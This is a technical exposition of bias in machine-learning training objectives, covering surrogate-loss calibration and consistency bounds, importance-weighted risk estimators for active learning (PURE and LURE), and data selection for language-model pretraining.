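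Wrong rankings are a more serious problem. The KL term measures distance from the prior, and a network can move far from random weights because it has learned real patterns in the data. A bound with a random prior penalises that learning as heavily as overfitting, which explains why reducing the penalty helped so much. A learned prior removes most of the unnecessary distance. Other complexity measures can fail more badly. Bazinet and colleagues cite evidence that bounds based on the size of a network's weights sometimes correlate negatively with performance on new data.

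Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues answered the ranking objection by showing that certificates can rank models well within one family. They trained a convolutional network more than 600 times on a tenth of the MNIST training data, always with a learned prior but with varying prior and optimiser settings. The certificates were clearly correlated with the test errors of the randomised networks, especially where errors were low. The correlation was weaker for ordinary networks with weights fixed at their average, which the theorem does not cover.

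Lamb and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes bounds with held-out data for choosing among compact updates. Choosing the update with the lowest bound led to an average test error of 21.7 percent. Holding out 10 percent of the training data and choosing the update with the lowest error on it led to 20.9 percent, even though those models trained on less data. Held-out data also gave tighter bounds than PAC-Bayes on the two smallest benchmarks once the held-out share reached about 10 percent. PAC-Bayes had the clearest advantage when fewer examples could be held out, with bounds up to 27 percentage points lower.

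## Replacing classification error with a convex loss

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified an error rate but trained on cross-entropy, because an error rate is hard to minimise directly. Nearly every classifier involves the same substitution. A surrogate loss replaces the original loss on each example and is usually easier to optimise. The common surrogates cause no objective bias if the model class contains every possible function, but in a small class the bias can be nearly as large as an error rate allows.

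### Why the error rate is hard to minimise

The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its average is the error rate, which is flat except where it jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

Other search methods do not remove the difficulty. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) cites a proof that learning the best linear classifier is NP-hard when no linear classifier is perfect, so almost certainly no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Under a cryptographic assumption, a related task is hard even for algorithms that may return any kind of classifier and only have to match the best linear classifier that leaves some room around its boundary.

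Convex losses avoid the problem for linear models. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum. If a model's output is linear in its weights and the loss is convex in the output, the training loss is convex in the weights, and standard methods can minimise it efficiently. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so its training loss is not convex, but the surrogate still provides a useful slope.

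With two classes, it is convenient to write the label y as +1 or −1. The model returns a score f(x), and the sign of the score is its prediction. The margin is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence in the right answer. The three best-known surrogates are functions of the margin:

- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), used in support vector machines;
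- the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is cross-entropy for two classes;
- the exponential loss, e⁻ᵐ, used in the boosting algorithm AdaBoost.

### The calibration function

A low surrogate risk is useful only if it implies a low error rate. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, derived the exact exchange rate between the two. Their argument begins with a single input whose label is +1 with probability η. If φ is the surrogate loss and the model gives the input a score a, the expected surrogate loss is

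C(a) = ηφ(a) + (1 − η)φ(−a).

Suppose η is at least one half, so that +1 is the better prediction. Predicting −1 instead raises the error rate by θ = 2η − 1. The calibration function ψ(θ) is the smallest excess surrogate risk that a score on the wrong side of zero can have. For the convex losses above, the best score on the wrong side is zero itself, which gives

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − min C(a).

For the hinge loss and scores between −1 and 1, C(a) is η(1 − a) + (1 − η)(1 + a), which simplifies to 1 − θa. C(a) rises as a moves away from this range, so the minimum is 1 − θ, at a = 1. Since φ(0) = 1, the calibration function is ψ(θ) = θ.

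For the logistic loss, the slope of C(a) is zero at a = ln[η/(1 − η)], where C(a) equals −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η). Subtracting this from φ(0) = ln 2 and substituting η = (1 + θ)/2 gives

ψ(θ) = ½[(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)].

This is the KL divergence from a coin that lands heads with probability η to a fair coin. It is at least θ²/2 by Pinsker's inequality, and almost exactly θ²/2 when θ is small.

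The last step extends the result from one input to the population. A model's excess error is the average of θ over the inputs, counting only those where its prediction is on the wrong side. At each of those inputs, the excess surrogate risk is at least ψ(θ), and elsewhere it is at least zero. Because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, Jensen's inequality gives

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ Rφ(f) − Rφ*.

Here R is the error rate, Rφ is the surrogate risk, and R* and Rφ* are the lowest values any function can attain. The inequality holds for every model and every population. Bartlett and colleagues also show that no tighter bound based on the excess surrogate risk is possible, because for any excess error θ, some population and model come arbitrarily close to equality.

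| Loss | Calibration function ψ(θ) | Cap on excess error when excess surrogate risk is 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.005 |
| Squared hinge | θ² | 0.071 |
| Logistic | About θ²/2 for small θ | 0.100 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.100 |

To halve the upper bound on excess classification risk, training must reduce the excess surrogate risk by a factor of four for the logistic loss, but only by a factor of two for the hinge loss.

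A surrogate is classification-calibrated if ψ(θ) is positive for every positive θ. As the excess surrogate risk then goes to zero, the error rate approaches the Bayes risk, a property called Bayes-consistency. The objective bias is therefore zero when the class contains all functions. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope. Their example of a loss that fails because of a kink at zero equals e⁻²ᵐ for negative margins m and e⁻ᵐ for positive ones. For any η between 1/3 and 2/3, the score that minimises the expected loss is zero, which favours neither class.

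The caps in the table are for the worst case, a population in which the two classes are almost equally likely at many inputs. If no input has a class probability between 0.3 and 0.7, then θ is at least 0.4 everywhere. For the logistic loss, ψ(0.4) is 0.082 and the ratio ψ(θ)/θ rises with θ, so θ is at most 4.9ψ(θ) at every input. An excess surrogate risk of 0.005 then caps the excess error at 0.024 instead of 0.1, and the cap shrinks in proportion to the excess surrogate risk. This holds even if the training algorithm makes no use of the gap in class probabilities.

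A surrogate can also help when data are limited. Bartlett and colleagues point out that for some very rich model classes, including some with infinite VC dimension, minimising a suitable surrogate gives guarantees about the resulting model's true error rate, while minimising the training error rate gives none.

### How the guarantee fails in a restricted class

Consider models that predict the sign of wx, where x is a single number and w is the only weight. In 90 percent of cases x = 1 and the label is +1. In the other 10 percent x = 20 and the label is −1. Any positive w errs on 10 percent of cases and any negative w on 90 percent. The hinge risk is

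0.9 max(0, 1 − w) + 0.1 max(0, 1 + 20w).

Between w = −0.05 and w = 1, the hinge risk equals 1 + 1.1w, which rises with w. Below −0.05 it equals 0.9(1 − w), which rises as w falls. The minimum is therefore at w = −0.05, where the hinge risk is 0.945 and the error rate is 90 percent. The objective bias is 0.8.

Another convex loss would not help. At w = 0 the slope of the surrogate risk is

0.9φ′(0) − 0.1 × 20φ′(0) = −1.1φ′(0),

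which is positive for every calibrated convex loss because φ′(0) is negative. A convex function that is rising at zero has its minimum below zero, so all of these losses choose a negative w. The error rate counts each case once, whereas the slope weights each case by its distance from zero. The distant cases have a total weight of 2.0 here, against 0.9 for the rest. If they were closer than x = 9, the hinge loss would choose a positive w.

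The inequality of Bartlett and colleagues still holds in this example. Some function classifies every case correctly with zero hinge loss, so the inequality bounds the excess error of 0.9 by the excess hinge risk of 0.945. However, no model in the class has an excess hinge risk below 0.945.

Adding an intercept would solve this problem, since a line with an intercept can separate the two groups. Ben-David and colleagues give a version that an intercept does not solve. A small share ν of cases is split equally between +1, where the label is −1, and −1, where the label is +1. The remaining cases lie at a short distance M from zero, and their labels match their signs. By symmetry the best intercept is zero. Minimising any calibrated convex loss then gives w the wrong sign whenever ν is greater than (1 − ν)M. With ν = 0.01 and M = 0.01, the best linear classifier errs on 1 percent of cases and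 the surrogate's minimiser errs on 99 percent. Making ν and M smaller can bring the minimiser's error rate arbitrarily close to 100 percent, so a low attainable error rate does not by itself guarantee that the minimiser's error rate stays below any level short of 100 percent.

Ben-David and colleagues then considered a stronger assumption. Suppose that the inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, and that some linear model with weights of length at most B has a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of cases. A larger B allows correctly classified cases to lie closer to the boundary. Under this assumption, the minimiser of the hinge loss has an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν. That linear model's hinge loss is zero on all but a share ν of cases and at most B + 1 on the rest, so its hinge risk is at most (B + 1)ν. The minimiser's hinge risk is no higher, and it bounds the minimiser's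 error rate because the hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss.

No convex loss can improve on this bound by more than a factor of two, because for each one there are populations on which the minimiser's error rate is at least (B + 1)ν/2, or one half if that is smaller. With B = 200 and ν = 0.0001, the hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most 2.0 percent. The worst case is at least 3.1 percent for the squared hinge loss and at least 12.5 percent for the exponential loss, because these losses penalise large negative margins more steeply. The logistic loss is nearly linear for large negative margins, and its proven lower bound grows in proportion to B, as the hinge loss's does. This ranking therefore differs from the table above, where the logistic and exponential losses have the same cap.

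### H-consistency bounds

Bayes-consistency compares a model with the best of all functions, which may be far outside the model class H. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) traces the search for a guarantee that takes H into account. In 2013 Philip Long and Rocco Servedio reported experiments in which losses without Bayes-consistency performed significantly better than a loss that had it. They argued for judging a loss by whether it leads to the best model in H, a property called H-consistency. Because this property concerns only the limit of perfect minimisation, later work developed H-consistency bounds, which apply to any model in H, including one trained on a finite sample.

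The general form, as Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, give it, is

[R(h) − R*(H)] + M(H) ≤ Γ([Rφ(h) − Rφ*(H)] + Mφ(H)).

The left bracket is the excess error of model h over the best model in the class, which is what the user wants to limit. The right bracket is the same difference for the surrogate risk, which training is meant to reduce. The function Γ converts surrogate risk into error and satisfies Γ(0) = 0. In simple cases it is the inverse of the calibration function.

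M(H) and Mφ(H) are minimizability gaps, one for each loss. For the surrogate, the gap is

Mφ(H) = Rφ*(H) − E[lowest expected surrogate loss at x that any model in H attains].

The first term uses one model for the whole population, while the second can use a different model from the class at each input. The gap is zero if one model is best at every input and large if the best model varies between inputs.

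In the example with w, the best single model has a hinge risk of 0.945. If w could vary between inputs, w = 1 would give zero loss at x = 1 and w = −0.05 would give zero loss at x = 20, so the hinge gap is 0.945. By the same reasoning, the gap for the error rate is 0.1. With Γ(t) = t, the bound for the hinge minimiser reads

0.8 + 0.1 ≤ 0 + 0.945.

Training has already reduced the surrogate's excess risk within the class to zero, so the right-hand side consists only of the gap, which neither more data nor a better optimiser can reduce.

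For this class, the bound is only a rearrangement of the one by Bartlett and colleagues. A class is complete if its models can produce every possible score at every input. The models wx can do this wherever x is not zero. Choosing the best model in a complete class separately at each input is the same as choosing among all functions, so the gap equals the difference between the best risk in the class and the best risk of any function. Each side of the bound then becomes an ordinary excess risk over all functions.

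H-consistency bounds improve on the older bound when the class limits the scores. Suppose that every score must lie between −2 and 2, that each input has only one possible label, and that some model in the class gives every input a score of magnitude 2 with the correct sign. This model makes no errors. Its logistic loss is ln(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127 at every input, whereas an unrestricted function could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Under the older bound, the model therefore has an excess surrogate risk of 0.127, which allows an excess error of up to 0.49. But no model in the class has a lower loss at any input, so the excess surrogate risk within the class and the minimizability gap are both zero. An H-consistency bound with Γ(0) = 0 then correctly gives an excess error of zero. Zhong derives explicit bounds for linear models and for neural networks with one hidden layer, including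 classes with limits of this kind.

These bounds do not limit the gap. It depends on the population as well as on the loss and the class, so nobody can calculate it exactly from a training sample. Mao and colleagues show that once training has reduced the surrogate's excess risk within the class to ε, the excess error is at most Γ(ε) + Γ(Mφ(H)) − M(H). If Γ is a square root, the bound can allow a large excess error even when the gap is small. Mao and colleagues treat the gap as the main basis for choosing among the common smooth losses, because these losses all have the same rate near zero.

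### Why smooth losses have a square-root rate

A loss is smooth if its slope changes gradually, without kinks. The logistic and exponential losses are smooth, and both have calibration functions close to θ²/2. A short calculation explains why. For a score a near zero,

C(a) ≈ φ(0) + θφ′(0)a + ½φ″(0)a²,

where φ″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero. The linear term rewards moving the score to the right side, and the curvature makes each further step less worthwhile. The best score is therefore proportional to θ, and the total gain over a score of zero is

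θ²φ′(0)²/[2φ″(0)].

When two classes are nearly tied, θ is small and θ² is much smaller, so a model can choose the wrong class with almost no increase in surrogate risk. The hinge loss, however, has no curvature at zero, so the surrogate risk falls at a constant rate as the score moves from 0 to the kink at 1. The total decrease is θ, however small θ is.

Mao and colleagues proved that the square-root rate is exact for every convex, twice continuously differentiable margin loss with a negative slope and positive curvature at zero. They extended the result to common losses for more than two classes, including cross-entropy. Rafael Frongillo and Bo Waggoner had earlier shown, under stronger conditions, that the rate for such losses is at best a square root. They had also shown that calibrated piecewise-linear losses have a linear rate.

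A slower rate does not by itself make the logistic loss a worse choice, because smooth losses are easier to optimise. After T steps of gradient descent on a smooth convex loss, the standard guarantee for the excess training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T. For the hinge loss, which has a kink, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. The logistic loss's slower rate means taking the square root of 1/T, which gives 1/√T, so both losses lead to the same rate for the classification error. A smooth convex loss with a linear rate would combine the faster optimisation of the logistic loss with the linear rate of the hinge loss.

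### Losses that are both smooth and linear

Two recent papers construct such losses. Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, gave the first general method, and Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, gave a family with explicit formulas. The main idea is easiest to see with two classes. Since curvature at zero causes the square-root rate, the loss should be a straight line around zero and bend smoothly further out. The logistic member of Mohri and Zhong's family is

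- 1 + 2 ln 2 − m for margins between −1 and 1;
- 2 ln(1 + e¹⁻ᵐ) for margins above 1;
- 2 + 2 ln(1 + e⁻¹⁻ᵐ) for margins below −1.

The pieces have the same value and the same slope, −1, where they meet, so the loss is convex and has no kinks. At an input where the better class leads by θ, moving the score from 0 to 1 lowers the expected loss by exactly θ. The calibration function is therefore at least θ, so if the excess surrogate risk is 0.005, the excess error is at most 0.005, as with the hinge loss. The square-root theorem does not apply to this loss because it requires positive curvature at zero.

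If the straight section runs from −τ to τ, the cap becomes the excess surrogate risk divided by τ. With τ = 0.1 the cap is 0.05, and as τ approaches zero the linear guarantee becomes useless. In Mohri and Zhong's calculations, a loss with τ = 0.00001 behaved like the ordinary logistic loss.

Cao and colleagues cover any problem with a finite number of possible predictions and any loss on those predictions. They use a standard recipe that turns a convex function of the class probabilities into a loss. Given the negative of the Shannon entropy, the recipe produces cross-entropy. Cao and colleagues first subtract from this function the lowest error rate attainable at those probabilities. For K classes with scores s₁ to s_K, the result is

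L(s, y) = min over π of ln Σ exp(sₖ + 1 − πₖ) − s_y,

where π ranges over all probability distributions on the K classes. Cross-entropy is the same expression without 1 − πₖ and the minimisation. The minimisation assigns more of π to the classes with high scores, which evens out scores that are nearly tied and removes the curvature there. With two classes, the loss is exactly half of the logistic Linear-Core loss above.

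The guarantee holds because, at each input, the excess surrogate risk exactly equals a non-negative term plus Σ πₖ × (excess error from predicting class k). The class with the highest score also has the largest πₖ, which is at least 1/K, so the excess error from predicting that class is at most K times the excess surrogate risk. Cao and colleagues prove that, for ordinary classification, the prediction rule in this framework selects the class with the highest score, although Mohri and Zhong describe the rule as non-standard.

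The factor K seriously weakens the bound when there are many classes. An excess surrogate risk of 0.005 gives a bound of 0.01 for two classes, 0.05 for ten and a meaningless 5 for a thousand. Cao and colleagues show that drawing the prediction at random from π removes the factor. Their loss also yields consistent estimates of the class probabilities, which the hinge loss does not. Frongillo and Waggoner's result implies that the loss cannot also be strongly convex, which would require its curvature to stay above some positive minimum.

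Mohri and Zhong sum their loss over pairs of classes and state a linear bound without the factor K. Their proof assumes that one set of scores can give every pair of classes its ideal margin. This is not generally possible with three or more classes, and the bound can fail. For an input with class probabilities of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, the lowest expected loss under the logistic version is about 4.2340. A model that scores the second class very slightly above the first, and both about 1.69 above the third, has an expected loss of about 4.2367. Its excess surrogate risk is about 0.0027, but its excess error is 0.02, more than seven times the stated limit. This problem does not affect the bound for two classes.

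Both constructions can still fail on restricted classes. They are convex and have a negative slope at zero, so minimizing either one in the example with w also gives a negative weight, which misclassifies 90 percent of cases. Mohri and Zhong present their result as an H-consistency bound, but the proof covers only complete classes, for which such a bound is equivalent to the older kind of bound.

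### Tests on noisy images and word sequences

Mohri and Zhong tested a one-sided version of their loss on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. This version is a straight line for all margins below 1. They corrupted some of the training labels, mostly on ambiguous images, and trained the same network for 50 epochs with each loss. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Setting for label noise | Cross-entropy | Linear-Core | Difference |
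|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.20 | 84.24 | 1.04 |
| 30% | 77.83 | 80.52 | 2.69 |
| 40% | 72.88 | 75.49 | 2.61 |
| 50% | 61.08 | 63.57 | 2.49 |
| 60% | 37.50 | 39.86 | 2.36 |

The headline figure of 2.6 percent is the middle of this range, in percentage points. Mohri and Zhong attribute the gain to the constant slope of the loss. They argue that under cross-entropy, where the slope for a mislabelled image depends on its margin, the optimiser can shift the decision boundary to accommodate wrong labels. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not include a hinge loss, which also has a constant slope for margins below 1, so the results do not show whether the smooth tail contributed.

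The largest reported speed-up comes from structured prediction, where the output is a whole object, such as a sequence with one label for each word. A structured support vector machine compares the correct sequence with the wrong sequence that currently violates the margin most. Finding that sequence at every training step takes time proportional to the square of the number of possible labels. Mohri and Zhong's loss is a sum over pairs of sequences, so its gradient can be estimated from a few random pairs. On a synthetic tagging task with 400 possible labels, this sampling made each training batch 23 times faster.

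Faster batches shorten training only if it does not need many more of them. On a similar task with 200 labels, the new method reached a test error below 0.35 in under 10 seconds, while the structured support vector machine took about 250 seconds. Mohri and Zhong also tagged parts of speech in English text after artificially enlarging the set of tags to 4,000. Their method reached 83 percent accuracy about 17 times faster than a conditional random field, a standard probabilistic model for sequences. The speed advantage comes from random sampling and would be much smaller with the few dozen tags normally used for English.

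### Predictions that feed an optimiser

The choice of surrogate also matters when a prediction is used to make a decision. Suppose two routes will take 10 and 11 minutes, and a courier takes the one with the shorter predicted time. Predictions of 5 and 6 minutes have a large squared error but lead to the faster route, whereas predictions of 10.6 and 10.4 have a small squared error but lead to the slower one. The relevant loss is the extra true cost of the chosen decision, which, like the 0-1 loss, jumps when the decision changes. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2022) replaces it with a convex upper bound called the SPO+ loss. For true costs c and predicted costs ĉ, this equals max over w of (c − 2ĉ)·w, plus 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c), where w ranges over the allowed decisions and w*(c) is the best decision under the true costs. The paper proves that minimising the SPO+ loss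 over all possible models leads to the best decisions on average, provided that the costs at each input have a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its mean and that the best decision for the mean costs is unique. With two options and costs of +1 or −1, the SPO+ loss is a rescaled hinge loss, so it has the same failures in linear classes.

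## Training on examples chosen for being informative

Even when training uses the loss that matters, its objective can be biased if the examples are not a random sample from the population. Active learning chooses a non-random sample on purpose. In pool-based active learning, an engineer has a large pool of unlabelled inputs and can label only some of them. An algorithm selects the inputs predicted to be most informative, people label them, the model trains on the labelled data, and the cycle repeats. For example, a hospital with 100,000 unlabelled scans might ask radiologists to read the 500 for which its current model's predictions are least certain.

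The chosen examples tend to be unusual or difficult, so a model's average loss on them usually overstates its true risk. Farquhar and colleagues call this gap active learning bias. They class it as statistical bias, which they distinguish from overfitting bias. Of 15 highly cited papers they checked on active learning with neural networks, two acknowledged the problem and none corrected it.

### Weighting by the probability of selection

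Suppose a pool has two points, and a model's loss is 1 on the first and 3 on the second. The pool's risk is 2. An algorithm draws one point to label, choosing the first with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. The expected loss on the drawn point is

(1/4) × 1 + (3/4) × 3 = 2.5.

Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each loss by the point's probability under a uniform draw and dividing by its actual probability of being drawn, q. Here the weight is 1/(2q), which is 2 for the first point and 2/3 for the second. The weighted loss is 2 whichever point the algorithm draws, so the estimate is always exact.

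The estimate has no variance because the probabilities are proportional to the losses. No algorithm can choose such probabilities in practice, since it would need to know the losses before it had the labels. Training also compares many models on the same examples, and the probabilities can be proportional to the losses of only some of them. For a second model with a loss of 2 on both points, the weighted estimate is 4 with probability 1/4 and 1.33 with probability 3/4. The average is still 2, but the estimate from a single draw can be far from it.

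### The PURE and LURE estimators

Labelling the same point twice wastes money, so active learning normally draws without replacement, which makes ordinary importance weights give a biased estimate. In the two-point pool, only one point is left for the second draw, so its probability is 1 and its weight is 1/2. If the first draw took the point with loss 3, the two weighted losses are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. In the other order, the average is 1.75. The expected estimate is 1.375, even though the whole pool now has labels and its risk is 2, because the second weighted loss accounts only for the part of the pool that was still unlabelled.

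Farquhar and colleagues' plain unbiased risk estimator (PURE) adds the missing part back. Let N be the size of the pool, M the number of draws, Lₘ the loss on the point drawn at step m, and qₘ that point's probability at that step. PURE is the average over all M draws of

aₘ = Lₘ/(Nqₘ) + (1/N) Σ Lₜ,

where the sum runs over the earlier draws. The first term estimates the contribution of the points that were still unlabelled, and the second is the known contribution of the others. In the example, the second draw now gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 or 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

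PURE gives early draws too much influence, because their losses reappear in every later term. If the algorithm labels both points of a two-point pool in random order, PURE gives the first a total weight of 1.5 and the second 0.5, where the obvious estimate would weight them equally. The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) removes this imbalance. Each aₘ is unbiased, so any weighted average of them with fixed coefficients is unbiased too. Farquhar and colleagues chose the coefficients so that every draw has an expected weight of 1, which gives

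(1/M) Σ vₘLₘ, where vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1].

Before draw m, N − m + 1 points remain, so uniform sampling makes the second bracket zero and every weight 1. When M is small compared with N, a point drawn at twice the uniform rate has a weight of about 1/2, and one drawn at a tenth of that rate has a weight of about 10. The weights approach 1 as the labelled share of the pool approaches 100 percent. LURE has lower variance than PURE under a mild condition on the draws.

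Both estimators are unbiased if the pool is a random sample from the population, every unlabelled point has a known, positive probability at every draw, and the probabilities do not depend on unseen labels. Many selection rules break the second condition by always taking the point with the highest score. If a tenth of the pool can never be chosen and has an average loss of 3, the estimate is too low by 0.3. An algorithm can avoid this by turning scores into selection probabilities or by occasionally picking a point at random.

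The remaining condition is that the model must not depend on the chosen examples. This holds when someone evaluates a finished model on a few selected test cases, a use that Farquhar and colleagues recommend, but not during training. LURE therefore removes active learning bias from the training objective but leaves overfitting bias.

### Linear regression and Bayesian neural networks

Selection changes the best-fitting model only if the model class cannot fit every part of the population at once. Suppose half the inputs are x = 1 and half are x = 3, the outcome is x², and the model is a straight line through the origin. The slope with the lowest squared error is 2.8. If an algorithm draws x = 3 nine times out of ten, the unweighted fit converges to a slope of 2.98, and the objective bias is 0.15. Importance weights of 5 for x = 1 and 5/9 for x = 3 restore the slope of 2.8. A model with a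 separate prediction for each input would predict both outcomes correctly with or without the weights.

In a regression experiment, Farquhar and colleagues fitted straight lines to a curved relationship, using a pool of 101 points, five of them in a small cluster far from the rest. The algorithm favoured points far from those it had already chosen, so it drew too many from the small cluster. Over 1,000 repetitions with 10 to 100 labels, training with either estimator gave lower test loss than training with the plain average, and the loss was nearly optimal even with few labels.

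Farquhar and colleagues' main experiment used a convolutional Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights, with about 80,000 parameters. The algorithm favoured images on which different plausible weights gave confident but conflicting answers. To make the task harder, they randomised 10 percent of the labels in the MNIST digits and made zeros 100 times as common as nines. They started with 10 labelled images and added one at a time. After every third addition, they trained separate networks on the same images using the plain average, PURE and LURE.

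For a fixed network, PURE and LURE removed the bias in the estimated risk, and on MNIST their variance was similar to or lower than that of the plain average. But using them as training objectives did not improve the networks in these experiments. On MNIST, test loss was slightly higher and accuracy slightly lower than with the plain average. The results were similar on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and on MNIST with balanced classes. With Monte Carlo dropout, another way to approximate a Bayesian network, the objectives performed about equally well.

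### Whether the two biases cancel

Farquhar and colleagues explain the difference by the opposite signs of the two biases. Active learning bias makes the training objective overstate the risk because the chosen examples are hard, while overfitting bias makes it understate the risk because the model has adapted to those examples. If the two are similar in size, they partly cancel, and removing only active learning bias leaves a larger total error. Their measurements fit this explanation, with overfitting bias small compared with active learning bias in linear regression, about equal and opposite on MNIST, and much larger on FashionMNIST.

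But these are errors in the value of the objective, and they can cancel without moving its minimum. The account can therefore explain test performance only if selection also makes the model overfit less. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that selection does this by acting as a kind of regularisation. Their FashionMNIST results count against this, because the networks trained on the plain average had more overfitting bias than those trained with the corrected objectives.

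If overfitting cancels the benefit of the correction, a neural network that overfits little should gain from it. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested this prediction with depth uncertainty networks, which average the predictions of subnetworks of different depths and can favour shallow ones while data are scarce. A companion paper, *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021), had found that these networks tend to overfit less than networks with Monte Carlo dropout.

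On nine regression datasets, with 40 repetitions each, LURE again removed the bias in the estimated risk of a fixed network, but training with it left the test loss essentially unchanged. This is evidence against the cancelling account, although the paper is inconsistent about which bias is larger. According to its introduction and its section on training, active learning bias is larger than overfitting bias, at least on some datasets, but a sentence in its section on overfitting has the reverse. If overfitting bias was larger, the account would not have predicted an improvement.

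Murray and colleagues propose a different explanation. Expected squared error is squared bias plus variance, and neither term can be negative, so they cannot cancel. Importance weights reduce the bias but make the trained model more sensitive to a few heavily weighted examples, so the fall in squared bias and the rise in variance may offset each other. This fits the null result but does not rule out a weaker form of the original account. In ridge regression, for example, accepting some bias can reduce variance by more than it increases squared bias.

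The variance explanation also has a problem. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the correction increased the variance of the estimated risk for linear regression, where it helped, and slightly reduced that variance for the network on MNIST, where it made results worse. But these variances are for fixed models, so a more direct test would compare how much the trained models' predictions vary from one selected sample to another.

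### Importance weights in networks that fit every example

Another possibility is that the weights have little lasting effect on flexible networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network predicted "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82 percent of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78 percent.

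The explanation comes from theory for linear models. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy by scaling up its scores. At scale s, the loss on an example with margin m is about e⁻ˢᵐ. Multiplying the loss by 256 gives

256e⁻ˢᵐ = e^[−s(m − 5.5/s)],

so the weight has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by 5.5/s. As s grows, that distance shrinks to zero, and the boundary ends up where it would have been without weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account along these lines. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) credits Byrd and Lipton, along with Sagawa and colleagues, with finding that loss weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

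The effect of the weights therefore depends on when training stops and on what keeps the scores small. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which has the same form as the ridge penalty, restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to lose their influence, far more than the three or four usual for fine-tuning. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect that reweighting the loss did not undo. In active learning, the choice of examples can therefore affect a large network even when their weights do not. But insensitivity to weights cannot fully explain Farquhar and colleagues' results, because they stopped training early and the correction made some of their networks measurably worse.

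### When biased selection is better

Correcting for selection can also discard the benefit of choosing informative examples. If the outcome in the earlier example, with inputs x = 1 and x = 3, is a fixed slope times x plus noise of variance σ², then the straight-line model is correct. Least squares estimates the slope from n random examples with a variance of σ²/(5n), where 5 is the average of x². Drawing x = 3 nine times out of ten raises that average to 8.2 and cuts the variance by 39 percent. Importance weights bring the variance back to exactly σ²/(5n) and remove no bias, because the unweighted estimate was already unbiased.

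Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) prove a general version of this result in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*. With many examples per parameter, the estimation error is roughly inversely proportional to the curvature of the expected training loss, which rose from 5 to 8.2 in the example. Biased selection can increase this curvature, while unbiased weighting leaves it unchanged. They show that the loss of accuracy from requiring unbiasedness can be arbitrarily large.

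They also trained a classifier on features of 34,345 images, using a separate model to decide which images to label. With good selection, training on as little as 40 percent of the images gave a test error close to that of training on the full sample, and in some cases lower. Favouring hard examples usually worked well, but when there were many parameters per example, the best rule sometimes favoured easy ones, and taking only the hardest could fail badly.

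### Selecting and weighting text for language models

Developers of language models usually have more text than they can train on, so they have to choose which examples to use. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) treats selection as an extreme form of weighting in which excluded examples have zero weight. Most recent methods use selection to change what the model learns and do not try to correct for the bias it introduces.

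Fan and Jaggi (2026) measure the consequences in *DAiSy*. Their method predicts how much each candidate document would reduce the loss on a small target set, then trains on those with the largest predicted reductions, without corrective weights. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, with high-quality educational pages as the target.

| Share of candidate text kept | Loss on general web text | Loss on educational text | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks |
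|---|---|---|---|
| All (uniform sampling) | 2.887 | 2.862 | 43.2% |
| About 1 in 4 | 2.997 | 2.691 | 45.0% |
| About 1 in 16 | 3.110 | 2.588 | 45.3% |
| About 1 in 64 | 3.166 | 2.544 | 46.5% |

Stricter selection is an improvement when judged by the benchmark average, because uniform sampling was itself a proxy for what the developers wanted. It would only add bias if the true risk were the loss on general web text. Some tasks still got worse. With the strictest selection, accuracy on elementary science questions rose from 47 to 62 percent, but accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 34 to 28 percent. Selection brought no clear gain when Fan and Jaggi used a target that resembled the general web text.

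The target can also fail to control what the algorithm selects. In a test with six languages, Fan and Jaggi used a benchmark target balanced across them. At the 1-in-16 setting, about 80 percent of the text the algorithm selected was Chinese, compared with 50 percent of the pool, and performance in the other five languages got much worse. Importance weights cannot correct this selection afterwards, because documents below the cut-off had no chance of being chosen.

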